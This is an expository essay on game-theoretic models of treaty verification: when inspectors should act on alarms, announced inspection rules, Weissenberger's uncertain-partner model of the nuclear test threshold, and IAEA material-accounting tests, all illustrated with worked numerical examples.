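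All this assumes that the state knows about the better test. If the inspector keeps the improvement secret, the state goes on violating at the old rate, and an alarm does mean a 36% chance of a violation. Her evidence is better, but there are about five times as many violations as there would be if the state knew. An intelligence agency that wants clear findings may prefer secrecy, but a government that wants the treaty to hold should usually publish the improvement.

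O'Neill developed a similar argument against the Reagan administration, whose officials had asked for verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance. In his game the observer isn't sure how much the other side would gain by cheating. One test flags 30% of violations and 20% of innocent cases, and a better one flags 76% of violations and 10% of innocent cases. Switching to the better test cuts the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%, but the probability of guilt the observer assigns after an alarm falls from 63% to 50%, the most ambiguous value possible. O'Neill puts the observer's expected benefit at 0.73 with the old test and 0.89 with the new one. The payoffs he states seem to give about 0 and 0.77, but the new test is better on either calculation.

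In O'Neill's example, a better test lowers the posterior probability of a violation after an alarm, whereas in Avenhaus's game that probability stays the same. O'Neill's old test is so poor that accusing after every alarm would not restrain the other side enough, so the observer also accuses in 2.6% of the cases without an alarm. She is undecided in those cases because the probability of a violation is at her break-even point, which is 50% with O'Neill's payoffs. An alarm is stronger evidence of a violation, so the posterior after an alarm is above 50%. With the better test, she is undecided after an alarm, so the posterior there is 50%. The other side's adaptation keeps the posterior at break-even after whichever signal leaves the inspector undecided.

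The same reasoning explains a stranger result from O'Neill, in which a better test leads to more cheating. He replaces a test that flags 44% of violations and 20% of innocent cases with one that flags 46% and 10%, and cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. With both tests, the observer is indifferent between accusing and not accusing when there is no alarm. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence of innocence with the better test, so cheating must be more common before an accusation is worthwhile. The observer still gains from the change because she makes far fewer false accusations, and the other side gains too.

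Wittman (1989) found a related paradox in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, that countries use verification technology less often as it improves. The same happens in Avenhaus's game, but the size of the effect depends on whether the technology misses fewer violations or raises fewer false alarms. Better detection lowers the share of alarms acted on from 31.5% to 26.5%, much as a higher fine reduces police patrols. Reducing false alarms hardly changes the share but reduces violations far more than better detection does.

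These results imply that even a good test would produce mostly false alarms if it deterred the other side from most violations. Critics will say that such a record means the test is poor or the other side is being accused unfairly. Both may be true, but the record alone doesn't establish either.

### Announcing the rule

Maschler began by observing that only the inspector can commit to a strategy first. She can publish her strategy, even a random one. The inspected state has already promised to comply, so it can hardly announce that it will break its word with some probability.

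Suppose the inspector announces that she will act on 31.5% of alarms, the same rate as in the unannounced game, and is bound to do so. The state still does equally well by violating or complying, but *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that compliance is its only stable response. If the state violated when she announced 31.5%, she could announce 31.6% instead, and the state would then do strictly better by complying. Since a tiny increase is always enough to secure compliance, no equilibrium can leave the inspector much worse off than that increase would.

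The violation probability falls from 0.69% to zero, although the inspector acts on the same share of alarms as before. Her expected loss per test falls from 0.083 (0.69% of 12) to 0.016, the loss from acting on 31.5% of false alarms, which occur in 5% of tests. The state's expected result is the same in both games.

An actual inspector would be foolish to announce the exact figure, because she knows the state's payoffs only roughly. If she announced 31%, the state would violate and her expected loss would be almost 10. She would lose far less by leaving a margin of safety. Even if she acted on every alarm, her expected loss would be 0.05 per test, less than without an announcement, and she would deter a state that stood to gain up to nearly 12 from an undetected violation.

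Acting on a random share of alarms is also a less efficient way to be lenient than ignoring the weakest alarms, which the inspector can do in Avenhaus's version of the announced game. With the example's numbers, an inspector who acts on 31.5% of alarms catches about a quarter of violations and falsely accuses a compliant state in 1.6% of tests. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width under compliance and violation, she can instead raise the alarm threshold until the test catches a quarter of violations, which lowers the false alarm probability to about 0.08%. She can then act on every alarm, and her expected loss is about 0.0008.

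In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, described a scale on which the intelligence agencies rated verification with a 10% to 50% chance of detection as "low" confidence. The one-in-four chance in this example falls in that range, but it is enough to cancel the expected gain from a violation, because the state would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by getting away with it. O'Neill objects that the scale leaves out false alarms, so a government could score 100% by declaring a violation whatever the evidence.

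Arms control officials complain instead that game theorists always assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that no one can show compliance is stable without working out what a state would gain by cheating.

### When the inspections can run out

Von Stengel extends the announced rule to multiple periods, with fewer inspections than periods, as in the test-ban dispute. He shows that the state complies as long as any inspections remain and violates once they run out.

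The simplest case has two months and one visit. A visit always catches a violation in progress, and the state loses 1 if it is caught and gains 1 if it gets away with a violation. The inspector announces a one-in-three chance of visiting in the first month and otherwise saves the visit for the second. If the state violates in the first month, it has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 1, for an average gain of one third. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspector will use her visit in the first month and leave it free to violate in the second, which is also worth one third on average. The state waits, so the inspector never catches a violation, and in one case out of three the state violates in the second month, after she has used her visit.

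Suppose there are 12 suspicious events a year, an invented figure, and a state wants to carry out one secret test. If the gain and penalty are again equal, von Stengel's formula gives a 55% chance of a violation with the three inspections that the Soviet Union offered in the test-ban talks. With the seven that the Americans wanted, the chance is 10%, so on these assumptions the difference between the two positions mattered.

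The inspector's announced probabilities depend only on how many periods and visits remain, so she doesn't need to know whether she has already missed a violation. She is worse off because the state can count her visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public random device to choose the dates, so that visits would never run out.

False alarms also add up over a series of tests. With a 5% false alarm probability in each of 12 monthly tests, a state that complied all year would have a 46% chance of triggering at least one. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that if it matters only whether a violation occurred, not when, the inspector need not raise an alarm until the last stage, when she has all the data. If delay matters, they judge a procedure by the average time until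 it raises an alarm, which should be long under compliance and short under violation. This approach better suits a treaty with a limited response window, though it means accepting more false alarms.

### Why the inspector would act on a false alarm

The announced rule has the same weakness as the coastguard's promise to board after every gap. If the rule deters every violation, the prior probability of a violation is zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it, so the inspector knows that every alarm is false. Unless something makes her act anyway, both sides return to the unannounced game.

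O'Neill thinks this is a good reason not to assume commitment. He argues that a sensible government would not carry out a threat that harmed itself unless some mechanism forced it to, and that modellers should assume commitment only if they can point to such a mechanism in the political world. This seems a fair demand. Some such mechanisms exist, although none works everywhere.

A treaty that requires a visit after every reading above a stated level should make false alarms less harmful to both sides, because the inspector is then doing her job and the host cannot take the visit as an accusation. According to Avenhaus and Okada, various international safeguards systems already notify inspectees of their procedures.

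It is much harder for a treaty to make a government impose sanctions or end its own restraint, and the inspected state fears these responses more than the visit. The problem is smaller if the visit settles whether the state committed a violation. O'Neill gives the example of a test ban under which inspectors drill for radioactivity whenever the seismic signal looks suspicious. The inspectors act on a doubtful alarm, but the government only has to act on what the drilling finds. If a visit left that question open, as it might when evidence is easy to move or erase, the government would still have to punish a state it believed was innocent.

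An automatic procedure goes further by taking the decision away from anyone who might be tempted to let an alarm pass, but it also prevents anyone from calling off the response after learning of an innocent explanation. This hardly matters if the response is a routine visit. If the response is to end the treaty, the false alarm probability determines how long a treaty between two honest parties will last. At 5% per test, it would last 20 tests on average, and at 0.08%, more than 1,200.

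An inspector who expects to apply her rule many times may also keep to it to protect her reputation. In the example, ignoring an alarm on which she had promised to act reduces her loss by 1. If the state notices and both sides return to the unannounced game, her expected loss rises by 0.067 per test, which cancels the gain after 15 tests. She therefore has a reason to keep the promise if she expects to stay in office, or expects the treaty to last, for much longer than that.

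But the state has to be able to see when the inspector breaks her promise. It can if both sides can read the instruments, but not if the alarm comes from a spy or a satellite whose findings she keeps secret. A promise to act on 31.5% of alarms is especially hard to check, because an inspector who ignores an alarm can always claim that the random draw came out that way. Von Stengel's inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with odds that the other side can verify. An inspector who set a high threshold and promised to act on every alarm would not need the wheel.

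These mechanisms matter less if compliance is very common but not universal. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified*, observes that inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases. That doesn't show that announced rules work, since a violation rate of 0.69% would also fit. It also allows for occasional violations that no rule prevents, for example by a laboratory that breaks the treaty without its government's knowledge. If that happened in one test period out of 145, an alarm from the original test would be true 10% of the time, and the inspector would lose nothing by acting on it. With the higher threshold, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 318, so a violation in one period out of 2,900 would be enough to make alarms true 10% of the time.

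## The nuclear test threshold: a prior over kinds of treaty partner

In most of the arms-control games so far, the inspector knows what the other state stands to gain or lose by cheating. Stein Weissenberger of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, dropped that assumption in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991). His inspector is unsure whether the other state wants to cheat at all. She assigns probabilities to the state's possible preferences instead of to the violation itself, so whether a state with given preferences cheats can still depend on how she inspects it.

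His example is a limit on the size of underground nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, set the limit at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations all over the world easily detect an explosion of that size (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*), but measuring its yield is difficult.

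### A threshold for an uncertain measurement

In 1974 American yield estimates had an uncertainty of a "factor of 2". If the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Suppose an inspector with such instruments has to tell a lawful test of 150 kilotons from an illegal one of 300, and challenges whenever her estimate exceeds some threshold. Weissenberger writes x for the share of violations she challenges and y for the share of lawful tests she accepts, so x is 1 − beta and y is 1 − alpha. The factor of 2 implies these values:

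| Threshold | Lawful tests accepted (y) | Violations challenged (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 97.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 87% |
| 250 kilotons | 93% | 70% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | 50% |

The inspector can choose any point on the curve through these pairs, but she can't raise x without lowering y unless her measurements improve. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, which van der Vink and Paine think well-calibrated seismic stations could have achieved, a threshold of 210 kilotons would put both x and y above 99%.

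The United States implicitly chose a low threshold. It had derived its formula for converting seismic readings into yields from explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. Waves from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan arrive stronger, so the formula overstates Soviet yields unless analysts correct for the difference. The formula had put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted the need for a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made violations less likely to pass as lawful, but it also made lawful tests near the limit more likely to look like violations.

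From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to van der Vink and Paine, a few estimates still exceed 150 kilotons after the best correction, but all lie within the scatter expected from lawful tests.

### What it takes to deter

Weissenberger assumes that the inspected state likes an undetected violation best, then compliance that the inspector accepts, then a violation that the inspector challenges. It likes a false accusation least, because a challenged violator keeps some benefit from the violation. The state complies if complying has a higher expected payoff than violating.

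To put invented numbers on this, let the four outcomes be worth 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to the state. Complying is then worth 0.8 × y on average, and violating is worth 1 − 0.8 × x. The state complies when:

0.8 × y > 1 − 0.8 × x, or x + y > 1.25

The state's temptation therefore sets a minimum for x and y together. A high y helps to deter violations because a state has less reason to comply if it expects to be accused whatever it does.

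Weissenberger's own illustration uses a simple curve, x² + y² = 1, which describes a rather weaker test than the seismic one in the table. The deterrence condition for the invented state holds on this curve between y = 0.956 and y = 0.294. At y = 0.956, the inspector challenges 29% of violations and falsely accuses in 4.4% of lawful tests. At y = 0.294, she challenges 96% of violations and falsely accuses in 71% of lawful tests.

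If deterrence works, there are no violations to catch, so she only has to worry about false accusations and should choose the upper end. Weissenberger also considers a pessimist who designs for the case in which deterrence fails, and so prefers the lower end. He admits that this is inconsistent, because the calculation that defines the range also implies that the state will comply. He defends it by arguing that the state is indifferent at the edge of the range, so nobody can say what it will do there.

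The threshold at the upper end is the same as the announced rule in Avenhaus and in Avenhaus and Okada, written in different notation, and it requires the same commitment. Weissenberger calls this threshold the game theory solution.

Setting the threshold there is also risky. In Weissenberger's example, the inspector's payoff is 1 if she accepts a lawful test, 0.7 if she challenges one, 0.3 if she challenges a violation and 0 if she misses one. Against the invented state, her expected payoff at y = 0.956 is 0.987. If she raises the threshold slightly, the state violates and her expected payoff drops to 0.088. A margin of safety guards against this. In an earlier report, Weissenberger looked for the threshold with the largest margin, where the state gains the most from complying rather than violating. He calls that approach ad hoc, and in the 1991 paper he models the uncertainty about the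 state directly.

### Three kinds of partner

Weissenberger allows for three types of state. A complier keeps the treaty and a violator breaks it, whatever the inspector does. A deterrable state would like to break the treaty but complies if the threshold makes cheating unprofitable. The inspector assigns probability p to the deterrable type and q to the violator, which leaves 1 − p − q for the complier.

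Suppose she thinks the state has a 70% chance of being a complier, a 20% chance of being deterrable and a 10% chance of being a violator. If her threshold deters, the probability of a violation is 10%. If it doesn't, the deterrable type violates too, and the probability is 30%. The probability of a violation therefore depends on the threshold she chooses, although her opinion of the state is the same in both cases. In the coastguard example, by contrast, the Bayesian officer had one prior for illegal trips and used it to choose between boarding and waiting.

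The violator type includes two kinds of state. The first prefers a challenged violation to accepted compliance, so no test could deter it. A good enough test could deter the second, but the inspector's current test does not. For example, a state that values the four outcomes at 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 will violate at every point on Weissenberger's curve, but a test with x and y both at 99% would deter it. A prior over types is therefore partly a judgement about the instruments, and the inspector has to revise it when they improve, even if she has learned nothing about the state.

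A laboratory might break the treaty without its government's knowledge. The possibility of a violator like this, whom the inspector's rule does not deter, gives her some reason to act on alarms even when the rule deters everyone else. In Weissenberger's example, a wrong challenge lowers her payoff by 0.3 and a right one raises it by 0.3. With the threshold at y = 0.956, she would therefore want to act on every alarm if the probability of such a violator were above about 13%.

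### Deterrence or a fixed chance of violation

To secure compliance from the deterrable type, the inspector must falsely accuse compliers more often. If deterrable states are rare enough, the inspector may do better to let them cheat. The inspector then treats the violation probability as fixed at p + q and picks the threshold with the highest expected payoff. Weissenberger calls this the Bayes solution.

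He works it out for the case without a violator type, q = 0. (In one place he describes this as the case of "no Compliers", but by his own definitions it is the violators who are missing.) The inspector's expected payoff without deterrence is:

p × 0.3 × x + (1 − p) × (0.7 + 0.3 × y)

She should keep raising the threshold as long as the expected gain from fewer false accusations exceeds the expected loss from more missed violations. With these payoffs and the curve x² + y² = 1, the two are equal when x / y = p / (1 − p). This is the same cost rule that applies to challenges. The likelihood ratio of an estimate exactly at the best threshold raises the prior odds to the break-even odds, which here are 1 to 1.

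With a 20% chance that the state is deterrable, the prior odds are 1 to 4. At the best threshold, y is four times x, which gives y = 0.970 and x = 0.243. Her expected payoff is then 0.807.

If she deters instead, everyone complies and her expected payoff is 0.7 + 0.3 × y, where y is now the highest value that still deters. This exceeds the Bayes solution's 0.807 whenever y is above about 0.36, which means deterrence is better unless it requires her to falsely accuse a lawful tester more than about 64% of the time. For the invented state above, deterrence requires a false accusation rate of only 4.4% and gives her a payoff of 0.987.

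The same comparison gives a critical probability for any value of y. The game theory solution is better above this probability, and the Bayes solution is better below it. The last column gives the probability below which even accepting every test without verification would be better than deterrence.

| Highest y that deters | False accusations of lawful tests | Critical probability | No verification beats deterrence below |
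|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| 0.36 | 64% | 19.9% | 19.2% |

A rough calculation explains the pattern. An inspector who deters loses 0.3 for each false accusation, while one who does not deter loses nearly 1 whenever the state turns out to be deterrable, because she misses most of the violations. The critical probability is therefore close to 0.3 × (1 − y).

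This is useful to an inspector who can't defend a particular prior. If deterrence is possible at y = 0.95, a colleague who puts the chance of a deterrable state at 5% and one who puts it at 60% should choose the same threshold. They should stop deterring the state only if they are more than 98% sure that it would comply unwatched. Disagreements about the prior begin to matter when deterrence requires a much lower y. At y = 0.50, a colleague who says 10% and one who says 20% should choose different thresholds.

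### When no verification is best

Weissenberger finds that, without a violator type, accepting every test is strictly the best policy only if the chance of a deterrable state is below the figure in the last column and challenging a violation leaves the inspector as badly off as missing it. If a challenge helps even a little, some very high threshold is better than accepting every test.

But the difference becomes trivial as the chance of a deterrable state falls. With a 20% chance, the Bayes solution is worth 0.807 and no verification is worth 0.800. With a 5% chance, the gap is about 0.0004, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. Weissenberger says that in practice it may not matter much which one the inspector chooses. He leaves the cost of the verification system to other work, but any realistic cost would probably make not verifying the better choice.

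"No verification" means something different when no state would comply. As the chance that the state can be deterred falls, the inspector does best to challenge every test, whatever the instruments show. Weissenberger regards this as equivalent to having no treaty.

### Changing views of the Soviet Union

Weissenberger finished the paper in January 1991, when American opinion on verification was changing. He writes that until recently the official view was that a successful treaty needed highly accurate verification. Kenneth Adelman, who had directed the US arms control agency under Reagan, now favoured arms control without formal agreements over treaties with elaborate checks. The lawyers Antonia and Abram Chayes described a move away from strict verification and punishment towards building confidence and settling disputes.

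The government had also softened its language. van der Vink and Paine report that in February 1990, in its first report on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration no longer accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the test limit. It said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate consented to ratification, 16 years after the signing.

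Weissenberger mentioned other reasons for the new views, such as the cost of precise verification and the political difficulty of punishing violations, but he thought the main one was that Americans had changed their minds about Soviet power and intentions. His model represents this change as a higher probability of facing a complier, which can move the inspector from the game theory solution to the Bayes solution and then to almost no verification. He hoped the model would let the inspector weigh how permanent the "new" Soviet Union was against the chance that the "old" one would return.

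The explanation is plausible, but power and intentions enter the model in different places. If Soviet violations had become less dangerous, a missed violation would do less harm relative to a false accusation. Suppose the loss from a false accusation were 0.6 on the inspector's scale instead of 0.3. She could then stop verifying at twice the probability of a deterrable state, without thinking any better of Soviet intentions. The change in American attitudes is compatible with either account or a mixture of both.

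The numbers also support relaxing verification less than the mood of 1990 did. If a test can deter violations with only a few false accusations, an inspector would need to be almost certain that the new Soviet Union would last before relaxing verification. The case for relaxing is stronger for treaties whose violations are hard to detect, because deterring them requires many more false accusations.

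### More than one degree of temptation

*Inspector leadership with incomplete information*, a 1991 chapter by Avenhaus, Okada and the game theorist Shmuel Zamir, deals with uncertainty about another player's payoffs or other characteristics, which game theorists call incomplete information. The announced rules in Avenhaus's own work and in his work with Okada assume that the inspector knows the inspectee's payoffs. If she doesn't, a rule just strict enough to deter one kind of state may fail to deter another that is more strongly tempted.

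A second invented state values accepted compliance at only 0.5 and a challenged violation at 0.1. To deter it on Weissenberger's curve, the inspector has to lower y from 0.956 to 0.68 and so make false accusations in 32% of lawful tests. That threshold also deters the first state, so neither state violates, and the inspector's payoff is 0.904.

Suppose, though, that she thinks she has only a 5% chance of facing the second state and otherwise faces a complier or the first state. If she leaves y at 0.956, the second state will violate, but her expected payoff is 0.942, which is higher than if she deterred every possible violator. She should lower the threshold only if the second state's probability is above about 9%. Even the best announced rule can therefore leave some violations, and how many depends partly on her prior and partly on her choice.

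Later researchers have generalised this kind of game. Freeman, Conitzer and colleagues study leaders who commit to a strategy, and can also send signals about it, when either side has private information that affects the payoffs. McCann and Dahan (2025) model an inspector who searches for illegal items hidden in many places. Neither side is sure what resources the other has, and the model again represents this uncertainty by types with given probabilities. The mathematics is much more powerful than it was in 1991, but someone still has to supply those probabilities.

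### What the model leaves out

With three types, the inspector needs only two probabilities, but she must also know the deterrable state's payoffs, because these determine the threshold that deters it. A mistake about them can put her past that threshold, where her payoff drops from 0.987 to 0.088. Weissenberger mentions a version with several deterrable sub-types, which reduces this risk but requires a probability for each. Analysts can also draw the unknown payoffs at random in a simulation, but they must then choose the distributions.

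In the model, all violations are alike, but a real state could have tested at 170 kilotons instead of 300. With a challenge threshold of 250 kilotons and the old factor-of-2 uncertainty, the inspector would challenge 70% of 300-kiloton tests but only 14% of 170-kiloton ones. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this acceptable because they thought an occasional undetected violation would bring little military advantage and sustained testing above the limit would be detected. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers can't predict a yield exactly.

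The model also has only one test, and the state decides once, so neither side can learn or adapt. The Soviet Union carried out about 278 underground explosions between 1976 and 1990. Over such a series, the inspector could learn about her partner, because a violator should produce more high readings than a complier. A deterrable state could learn too, and might comply until the inspector relaxed.

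The inspector may not prefer accepted compliance to every other outcome, although Weissenberger assumes that she does. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to go on testing nuclear weapons and used doubts about verification to delay a complete ban. Reagan's officials insisted on a method that uses a cable buried about ten meters from the explosion, which is useless against secret tests. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the article plainly favours a ban, but it also quotes a former Pentagon official who wrote that opponents of further limits regarded such shortcomings as "virtues".

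In 1988 Soviet scientists watched the Americans demonstrate the cable in Nevada. It measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty, and the American ambassador to the talks said neither side had a problem with it. Both governments treated the reading as a measurement error, as an inspector would if she were nearly sure that her partner was a complier. Washington had previously called Soviet tests with similar readings likely violations.

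The prior over types is as subjective as a prior over violations. Weissenberger offers no way to measure it, and with only one Soviet Union, it can't be estimated from frequencies. Before any suspicious reading, analysts can at least argue about a state's preferences from its politics, its military needs and what it has given up to keep earlier agreements. But they can also overlook possibilities, such as the treaty partner breaking up. In December 1991, eleven months after the paper's date, the Soviet Union dissolved into several states with nuclear weapons on their territory.

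## Nuclear material accounting: detection goals set without a prior

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. To check a plant's accounts, it chooses the size of loss it wants to detect, the probability of detecting such a loss, and the false alarm rate it will tolerate. It can do this without estimating how likely the state is to cheat, whereas Weissenberger's inspector had to make that judgment about the Soviet Union before she could choose a threshold.

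### Balancing the books

To audit a nuclear plant, inspectors take the stock of nuclear material at the last inventory, add what has come in and subtract what has gone out. The difference between this figure and the stock they now find is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. MUF should be zero in a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, but it is almost never zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error.

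The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg; the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. According to the glossary, the expected standard deviation of a material balance at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is about 1% of the plutonium involved.

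Suppose a state removes 8 kg and leaves the records alone, hoping that measurement error will hide the loss. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, set out the standard test for this case. MUF follows a bell curve around zero if nothing is missing and around 8 kg if 8 kg is missing, and the inspector raises an alarm if MUF exceeds a threshold. The false alarm probability (alpha) determines the threshold, and the chance of detection follows from it:

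detection probability = Φ(M / σ − z)

Here M is the missing amount, σ is the standard deviation of MUF, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. z depends only on alpha and is 1.645 for an alpha of 5% and 2.326 for 1%.

With an alpha of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.43 kg, the threshold is 1.645 × 2.43, or 4 kg. The missing 8 kg is 3.29 standard deviations, so the detection probability is Φ(1.65), or 95%. If the standard deviation is 8 kg, the detection probability falls to Φ(−0.645), or 26%. The first column of the table shows how much plutonium would produce each standard deviation at a 1% error.

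| Plutonium in the balance | Standard deviation | Detection of 8 kg, alpha 5% | Detection of 8 kg, alpha 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 kg | 2.43 kg | 95% | 83% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% | 1% |

In the last row, the test is hardly better than raising alarms at random. An inspector who wants 95% detection at such a plant has to demand better measurements, draw up balances for smaller quantities, or rely on other methods, such as cameras and seals.

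A state can also falsify the records, so that the books balance but some containers hold less than the labelled amount. Inspectors can detect this only by measuring containers themselves, and they usually measure a random sample. The IAEA commonly plans samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. Take a store of 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. To get 8 kg, the state must empty at least four of them. Under the glossary's formula, inspectors must check 11 cans for a 20% chance of picking an empty one, 32 for a 50% chance and 88 for a 90% chance. If the state takes a little from many cans instead, inspectors are more likely to pick a tampered can but need a more precise instrument to detect the loss.

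### The best test for a given false alarm rate

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a justification for using a simple threshold. They proved that, among all tests with a false alarm probability of at most alpha, the test with the highest detection probability raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the reading is high enough.

Alpha limits the total probability of a false alarm. Each MUF reading that the inspector treats as an alarm increases the false alarm probability by the probability of that reading when nothing is missing, and increases the detection probability by its probability when 8 kg is missing. She should therefore include the readings with the highest ratio of the second probability to the first, and stop when the false alarm probability reaches alpha. For two bell curves of equal width, this likelihood ratio always rises with MUF, so the best choice is to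 raise an alarm for every reading above some threshold.

A Bayesian inspector would rank the readings in the same order but set the threshold differently. She raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio times the prior odds of diversion exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed diversion. With this rule, we can work backwards from the IAEA's kind of threshold to the prior that would justify it. Suppose missing a diversion is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At the plant with a standard deviation of 2.43 kg and an alpha of 5%, a reading exactly at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the threshold is right for an inspector with prior odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. At the plant with a standard deviation of 8 kg, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 3.1, and the implied prior is 3%.

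Nobody at the IAEA need believe either figure. But a Bayesian who put the probability of diversion at 9% in both plants would set the threshold at 4 kg in both. At the less accurate plant, she would accept a 31% false-alarm rate and detect 69% of diversions. Using the same false-alarm rate everywhere has the same effect as trusting some plants more than others.

When alpha is 1%, measurement error alone would rarely trigger an alarm, so an alarm is a good reason to investigate. But an inspector with no prior can't say how likely a diversion is, which makes the alarm weak grounds for accusing anybody. Reading it as a 99% chance of a diversion would be the base-rate fallacy.

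### A thief who knows the test

The Neyman-Pearson argument requires a definite alternative to honesty. Over several balances there are many, because a state that wants 8 kg can take it all at once or a little at a time. Avenhaus and Zamir deal with this by treating the choice as a zero-sum game. The inspector picks a test with a false alarm probability of at most alpha to maximize the detection probability, and the state divides the diversion between periods to minimize it. Avenhaus and colleagues also cover material accountancy in their 2002 survey of inspection games.

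For example, a plant might draw up two balances a year, each with a standard deviation of 2 kg. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the errors are independent. An inspector might test each balance separately and set the thresholds so that the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 5%. If the state takes 8 kg in one half-year, she has a 98% chance of detecting it. If it takes 4 kg in each, her chance falls to 77%, so a state that knows her test will divide the diversion equally.

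The inspector does better to add the two balances and test the total. The total has a standard deviation of 2.83 kg, and she detects the loss of 8 kg 88% of the time however the state divides it. The state therefore can't improve on an equal division, and she can't improve on testing the total against an equal division, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Neither side can gain by changing its plan, so 88% is the value of the game.

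In real accounts the errors are not independent, because one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock, and any error in measuring it affects both balances. Avenhaus and Zamir show that testing the total is still best when the errors are jointly normal. If two balances are equally uncertain, the state still does best to divide the diversion equally between them.

This makes the mid-year inventory useless, since an error in it cancels out when the inspector adds the balances. The result assumes that it doesn't matter when she discovers the loss, but it usually does. According to the IAEA's glossary, converting plutonium metal into weapon components takes about 7 to 10 days and converting plutonium oxide takes one to three weeks, so an alarm at the end of the year may come long after it is too late to respond. In a second model, Avenhaus and Zamir make early detection valuable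 and let the state abandon a diversion halfway if the first balance looks too suspicious. The inspector then sometimes raises an alarm after the first balance. The equations have no simple solution, so Avenhaus and Zamir solve them numerically.

### Wald's theorem and its limits

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald applied the theory of zero-sum games to statistical decisions in general. He treated the decision-maker as playing against Nature, who chooses the state of the world. Under suitable conditions:

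smallest possible worst-case expected loss = largest expected loss that any prior can force on the best rule for that prior

The prior on the right is the least favourable prior, and the minimax rule is a best response to it. This is why a Bayesian with a prior of 43% could also follow the coastguard's minimax policy.

The equation holds if there are finitely many states of the world and actions, losses are bounded and the decision-maker may randomise. With infinitely many states, it needs further conditions. It is enough, for example, that the states form a closed and bounded set and that expected losses vary smoothly across it. Without such conditions, a least favourable prior may not exist. For example, if a quantity could be any number, the loss is the squared error and there is one measurement with normally distributed error, the minimax estimate is the measurement itself. This estimate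 is not optimal under any prior, although the optimal estimates under flatter and flatter priors approach it.

Even when a least favourable prior exists, some best responses to it may not be minimax. A coastguard with a prior of 43% is indifferent about boarding trawlers that show no gap, so never boarding them is as good as boarding 52% of them, but only the 52% policy minimises the worst-case loss.

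In the accounting game, the least favourable prior is certainty that a state diverting 8 kg will take 4 kg in each half-year. A rational diverter would do this, because in a zero-sum game the least favourable prior is the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Here the minimax approach is also a good prediction of what the inspector will face, because a state that has decided to steal plutonium wants the detection probability to be as low as possible.

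When a state decides whether to steal, however, it cares about its own losses and not only about harming the inspector. It loses from a false accusation and may lose far more from a war. In the arms inspection example, the inspector loses at least 3 if the state violates and at most 1 if it complies, so her least favourable prior is a violation probability of 100%, and the minimax rule is to challenge regardless of the test result. With the same payoffs, the equilibrium violation probability is 0.69%. A state that expected a challenge every time would comply, because it would lose 3 by violating and only 0.5 by complying. The minimax rule therefore protects the inspector against a state that would accept a larger loss to harm her, but it makes her constantly accuse an innocent state.

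### Choosing alpha and the detection goal

The accounting game takes alpha as given. According to the glossary, the IAEA sets it before the test and keeps it small, for instance at 1%, to limit the false anomalies that inspectors have to investigate. This is a judgement about the consequences of errors. If the agency tested 200 balances a year, an invented figure, and every state were honest, an alpha of 5% would produce about ten false alarms and an alpha of 1% about two. The lower alpha saves a lot of work and embarrassment, but at the most accurate plant in the table the test misses 17% of diversions instead of 5%.

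The detection goal is also a judgement. The IAEA's stated purposes include deterring states through the risk of early detection, but the IAEA describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary, so a goal of 90% is not calculated from what would deter a state.

For such a calculation, Avenhaus and Zamir add a second game, which is not zero-sum and determines both the false alarm probability, alpha, and the probability of diversion. In equilibrium, alpha makes the state indifferent between diverting and complying. For the state in the arms inspection example, a detection probability of about 25% is enough. At the plant with a standard deviation of 8 kg, this requires an alpha of 4.9%, so the test's 26% detection probability, though low, is just sufficient. At the more accurate plant, it requires an alpha of only about 1 in 27,000.

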